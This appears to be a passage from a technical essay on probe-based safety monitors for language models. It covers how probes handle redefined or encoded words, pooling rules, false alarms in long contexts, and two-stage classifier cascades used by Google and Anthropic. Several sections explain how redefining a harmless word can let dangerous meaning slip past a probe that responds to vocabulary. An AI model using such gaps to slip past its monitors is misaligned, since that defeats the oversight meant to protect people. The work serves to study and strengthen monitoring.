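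Even a high score on encoded text may not show that a probe detects meaning. Fang and Marks decoded English words from the model's later layers while it was writing in code. If the model turns "qbpgbe" back into "doctor" internally, the activation may regain the trace of the English word as well as its meaning. A probe that detects only that trace would then work on the cipher but would still treat a redefined "doctor" as medical. The result from He and colleagues is compatible with this explanation.

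Training also gives a model far more practice than a prompt does. Before training their model, Fang and Marks tried to get four open models to reason in ROT-13 through instructions alone. None could do so legibly, even when asked about the capital of Hawaii, although Claude 3.5 Haiku could. Applying one definition is much easier than learning a cipher, and current models can often apply one well. But training on a cipher can teach a model to represent "qbpgbe" much as it represents "doctor", whereas a glossary may only link "doctor" to "forest" for the model to look up later.

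The cipher results would carry over to words redefined in the prompt only if the definition led the model to represent the new meaning at the token the probe reads, along the direction the probe learned from ordinary text. The new meaning would also have to outweigh any remaining trace of the old one by enough to move the probe's score across a threshold set on ordinary text. The cipher and translation studies don't test this last requirement, because the encoded and translated words have no old meaning to outweigh.

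An invented word, used like Wang's neutral words, would help to separate these requirements. Suppose a glossary defines both "blicket" and "forest" as "doctor". If a medical probe responds to "blicket" but not to "forest", the old meaning of "forest" is the likely obstacle. If the probe responds to neither word, even though the model uses both correctly, the new meaning probably isn't reaching the probe in a form it can detect.

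## Monitors in production: false alarms, pooling and long contexts

Most of the tests so far scored one short text at a time. A monitor in a commercial chatbot scores whole conversations. Almost all of these are harmless, and some are hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Whether one wrongly scored word causes a false alarm depends on how the monitor combines token scores, where its threshold lies, and whether anything checks a text after the probe flags it.

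### Where companies use probes

Google's probes on Gemini detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These resemble requests for help with defensive security or ordinary programming, so a probe that only recognised the topic would flag many legitimate users. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes made only slightly more errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

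*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an Anthropic system that uses a linear probe as a first filter. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the user's message and the reply together. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

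In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's first published classifiers had refused 0.38%. Two intermediate versions without a probe refused 0.036% and 0.038%, slightly less than the new system flagged, but the new system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier run on all traffic.

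Probes have remained in use since then. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists probes as the basis of that model's monitoring for cyber misuse. Anthropic describes the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 without stating whether they are probes. It deliberately set them to block some benign requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, with a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 but reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. If such a classifier responds to words, a wider margin will block more texts that use an alarming word in a harmless sense.

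### From short prompts to very long ones

Glossaries and definitions often appear in long documents such as manuals and contracts, and long documents were a serious problem for probes. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short texts, then tested them on requests that included large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose the passage has 200 tokens that each score +8, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 1,000 tokens the mean is +0.8, but in a text of 900,000 it is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the passage.

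An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but its weights must add up to one. If each of the 200 tokens gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, they hold 96% of the total weight in the short text and about 2% in the long one.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but gives a long text many chances to cause a false alarm. If every token had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of a stray high score, a 1,000-token text would set off the monitor about 0.01% of the time, and a 900,000-token text about 9% of the time.

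The results in the table follow this pattern. The last column covers harmless conversations about computer security.

| Classifier | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | Long ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
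| Attention-trained probe, highest token score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The long harmful inputs contained different requests from the short ones, so the first two columns differ in more than length. All the classifiers received the same long inputs, so the large differences between classifiers must come from how they combine and learn from tokens. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations, so small differences mean little.

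Kramár and colleagues selected the fifth design for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest average as the score. A short passage can therefore raise the score no matter how long the text is, while a single stray token has less effect than under a plain maximum. Training an attention probe on long texts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

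The new design flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. The threshold may be part of the reason, because the researchers set it using validation data that contained ordinary and harmful prompts but no harmless security questions. Such data would presumably also lack texts that redefine an alarming word.

### Why a few words can set off a monitor

The pooling rule matters even in a short text. Suppose a 200-token text uses an alarming word four times, always with a harmless meaning, and the uses are at least 16 tokens apart. The probe responds to the word rather than its meaning, so it scores each use +8 and every other token −1.

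| Pooling rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token | – | +8 |
| Mean of all tokens | (4 × 8 − 196) / 200 | −0.82 |
| Highest mean over 16 tokens | (8 − 15) / 16 | −0.44 |

With a threshold of zero, only the first rule raises a false alarm. The probe is equally wrong about the word in all three cases, so a monitor can pass this test without distinguishing the word's meanings. The result also depends on how far apart the uses are. If two of them fall within the same 16 tokens, that window's mean is (16 − 14)/16, or +0.125, and the monitor flags the text.

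Monitors that score a reply as the model writes it often use a running average instead of a window, because they then have to store only one number:

new average = α × current token's score + (1 − α) × previous average

If the average is steady at −1, one use of the word raises it to 3.5 when α is 0.5, but only to −0.1 when α is 0.1. The running-average probe in the earlier table used 0.5, so its score depended mostly on the last few tokens, which may explain why it flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. He and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.7 and got the best results with 0.1.

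### Requiring evidence from more than one place

He et al. studied false alarms on expert discussions of biology and chemistry, which share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests. They argue that these false alarms result partly from how probes are trained. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe scores individual tokens, and common training methods attribute the label mainly to the highest-scoring tokens. Technical terms easily distinguish harmful exchanges from everyday ones, so the probe learns to score those terms highly. Earlier probes had this problem even though their training data included many harmless scientific exchanges.

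*Constitutional Classifiers++* had already introduced two changes to training, averaging scores over windows of 16 tokens and giving high-scoring windows more influence on the loss. The weighting makes sense because a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly, and training shouldn't force the probe to score its opening as harmful. The same applies to a text that redefines a word halfway through, since the tokens before the definition can't reflect it. But the weighting also lets a few windows dominate training.

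He and colleagues keep the 16-token windows and replace the weighting with the average of the eight highest windows:

text score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈) / 8

where z₁ to z₈ are the means of those windows. To get a high score, a harmful exchange now needs several high windows, and a harmless one has to keep even its eight most suspicious windows low.

This requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. One token belongs to up to 16 windows, so a single alarming word can appear in all eight of the highest-scoring ones. In the earlier illustration, the top-eight average is −0.44, the same as the highest window. The rule makes a difference when a peak is narrow. If two uses of the word are 12 tokens apart, only four windows contain both. Those four have a mean of +0.125 and the next four have a mean of −0.44, so the top-eight average is −0.16 and the text's score stays below zero.

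The second change is a penalty on uneven scores:

penalty = Σ pₜ (zₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here zₜ is the mean of the window ending at token t, pₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with zₜ, and μ is the weighted average of all the windows. The penalty is zero if every window has the same score, and it grows when a few stand out from the rest. He and colleagues apply it only to harmless training exchanges, because a harmful exchange may contain real evidence in separate places. Applying it to harmful exchanges as well usually made the results slightly worse.

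Both changes affect only training. The finished monitor uses a running average, so any improvement has to come from the weights the probe learned.

On biological conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%. Detection improved much more at the low false-alarm rates that matter for monitoring. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless exchanges, the share of harmful exchanges detected rose by 35.55%. This figure is probably in percentage points, because the paper reports another gain, from 65.35% to 82.15%, as 16.80%.

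That other gain is in log-space AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest of these. Using the top eight windows raised the score from 65.35% to 78.83%, and the penalty added the remaining 3.32 points. In chemistry, the same two changes raised the score only from 78.93% to 81.68%, and results varied by one to three points between training runs. On general high-stakes conversations, the gain was at most 1.1 points for any of the three main models, and some older probes did better.

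He and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to the question of redefined words. They put 64 alarming biological terms into innocent requests, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and translations, and kept the 448 prompts that a language model rated clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the standard biology tests, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The new method beat the older window method by 1.53 points on one model and 2.66 on another. The words kept their ordinary meanings, so the test shows that alarming vocabulary still affects these probes, but it doesn't show how they respond when a prompt redefines a word. He and colleagues also report that their method performs worse in long professional conversations dense with technical terms, as the window arithmetic would suggest.

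Pooling can't correct a probe that tracks the wrong thing. Suppose a different probe tracks meaning perfectly, and a text uses a normally harmless word four times with a dangerous meaning. If the probe gives each use +8 and every other token −1, the scores are the same as before, but averaging now removes a correct alarm instead of a false one. Averaging works well on ordinary traffic because harmful exchanges usually contain evidence across many tokens, but a redefinition may leave that evidence in only a few.

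### Rare harm and the cost of alarms

In the earlier example, 100 requests in a million were harmful, and a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest raised about 10,000 false alarms. If it detects 90 of the 100 harmful requests, its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 0.9%. A company that refused every flagged request would refuse about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

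Suppose 1,000 of the harmless requests use an alarming word in a harmless sense, and the monitor flags 80% of those. The overall false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to about 1.08%. A developer who watches the overall rate would hardly notice, although the monitor would be almost useless to people who write that kind of text.

Running a second classifier on the flagged requests greatly improves precision. If it also detects 90% of harmful requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones it receives, 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones remain, and precision rises to 45%. This assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors. If both react to the same alarming words, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

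In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on exchanges from people testing the system, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and a text classifier combined also missed less than the two text classifiers combined. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so it needs a second stage most where technical vocabulary is common.

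Google's researchers also got a lower error by combining their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using either classifier alone. The probe referred uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini. Beyond a certain point, referring more cases increased the error, because the probe was sometimes right where Gemini was wrong. The uncertainty in these comparisons is large, and most of the error bars overlap.

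### Changes that might help with redefined words

Several changes could make a monitor depend less on the word itself. No published study appears to have tested any of them on a harm probe with redefined words, so the evidence for each comes from work on related problems.

A developer could train a probe on redefined words, labelled by meaning. Schwarz's classifiers improved greatly after training on harmful and harmless requests that shared a topic, which suggests that varied training data can make a probe less dependent on vocabulary. But Lampinen and colleagues' retrained probe handled the kind of conflict in its training data and failed on another. The training data would therefore need to include definitions, implied meanings and many different word pairs. The developer would also have to check that the model adopts each new meaning, because otherwise some labels would describe a meaning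 that isn't in the activations.

This training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary texts, where the word is useful evidence. In the noisy version of the toy model with a = 3 and b = 1, a probe trained on ordinary texts had an AUROC of 0.93 on them and 0.12 on redefined ones. Training on all four cells equally would give 0.68 on both. Since redefinitions are rare, a company might reasonably prefer the first probe.

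**Choosing the layer on redefined texts.** Training on all four cells lowers the AUROC on ordinary texts much less at a layer that represents meaning more strongly. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the AUROC falls only from 0.90 to 0.88 on ordinary texts and rises from 0.82 to 0.88 on redefined texts. The layer that does best on redefined texts may do slightly worse on ordinary ones.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe that read every layer at once let fewer harmful exchanges through than probes that read any smaller selection of layers. Reading every layer might also help when a word is redefined, because the probe could use one layer to correct another. For example, if an early layer contains 3s and a later one contains 3s + m, where s represents the word and m its meaning, subtracting the first from the second leaves only m. But training on ordinary texts doesn't favor that subtraction,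 because s and m always agree in them. Activations from every layer also take a lot of space to store for training, and Anthropic's researchers found it faster to recompute them.

He and colleagues found that probes often work better on the updates from attention heads or multilayer perceptrons than on the residual stream. In chemistry, probes on the perceptrons' outputs scored 6.6 to 12 points higher in log-space AUROC than probes on the residual stream. These outputs don't directly include the word's embedding, which remains in the residual stream, so they might also carry less information about the word itself. This is speculative, because each update is computed from an earlier activation and can copy that information from it.

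**Reading later tokens.** David and Fomin's results with scrambled weekdays suggest that a new meaning may be easier to detect after the word than at the word itself. A probe that reads only the user's message may therefore stop too early, while one that also reads the reply can use tokens where the model has begun to apply the definition. Anthropic's probe already reads both, and Kramár and colleagues name training on model outputs as an important next step.

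The probe may detect the meaning only after the model has written part of its answer, and the user may already have read that part unless the system holds the text back. Checking more tokens also creates more chances for a false alarm, so the developer would have to set the threshold again.

A developer can recalibrate the threshold without retraining the probe, but lower false-alarm rates usually mean more misses. Kramár and colleagues repeated their analysis with misses counting one fifth as much. The rolling-window probe then flagged 2.0% of harmless security questions instead of 6.7%, but missed 16.7% of short harmful requests instead of 8.6%.

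A separate threshold for texts that contain definitions would leave the results for other texts unchanged. The system would first have to recognise texts with definitions, which is fairly easy for a glossary but much harder when a text only implies a new meaning. A separate threshold also can't help if the probe ranks redefined texts in the wrong order.

**Adding a classifier that reads the whole text** seems the most promising remedy for false alarms, because a capable language model can read and apply the glossary. In Wu and Xiao's tests, GPT-6 Astra almost always followed the new definition, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often failed to, so a cheap second classifier may not be good enough. The classifier also has to receive the part of the conversation that contains the definition.

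The way a system combines the two scores matters too. In Google's design, a request that scores above an upper threshold counts as harmful without going to the second classifier. An alarming word with a harmless meaning could score so high that nothing checks it. Anthropic's system sends every exchange above the probe's threshold to the second classifier, but then uses both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

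If the probe's score is still +8 after smoothing, the classifier's score must be below about −9.8 to bring the total under zero. If the probe's score is +2, a classifier score of −2.5 is enough. A developer could use only the classifier's score for texts that redefine words, but would lose the benefit of combining two different kinds of evidence.

A second classifier helps much less with misses. When a usually harmless word is used with a dangerous meaning, a probe that responds to the word rather than its meaning gives it a low score, and the text never reaches the classifier that might have caught it. Lowering the probe's threshold would send more texts to the second classifier, which accounts for nearly all of the system's compute. If it processed 11% of traffic instead of 5.5%, that compute would roughly double.

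The system could instead send the second classifier every text that appears to define a familiar word, whatever the probe's score. The extra computation would depend on how common such texts are, and the system would still miss texts that imply a meaning without stating it. Sending a random 1% of low-scoring traffic as well would catch some of these. It would catch only about 1% of all the probe's misses, but the developer could use the sample to estimate how many there are and to retrain the probe on real examples.
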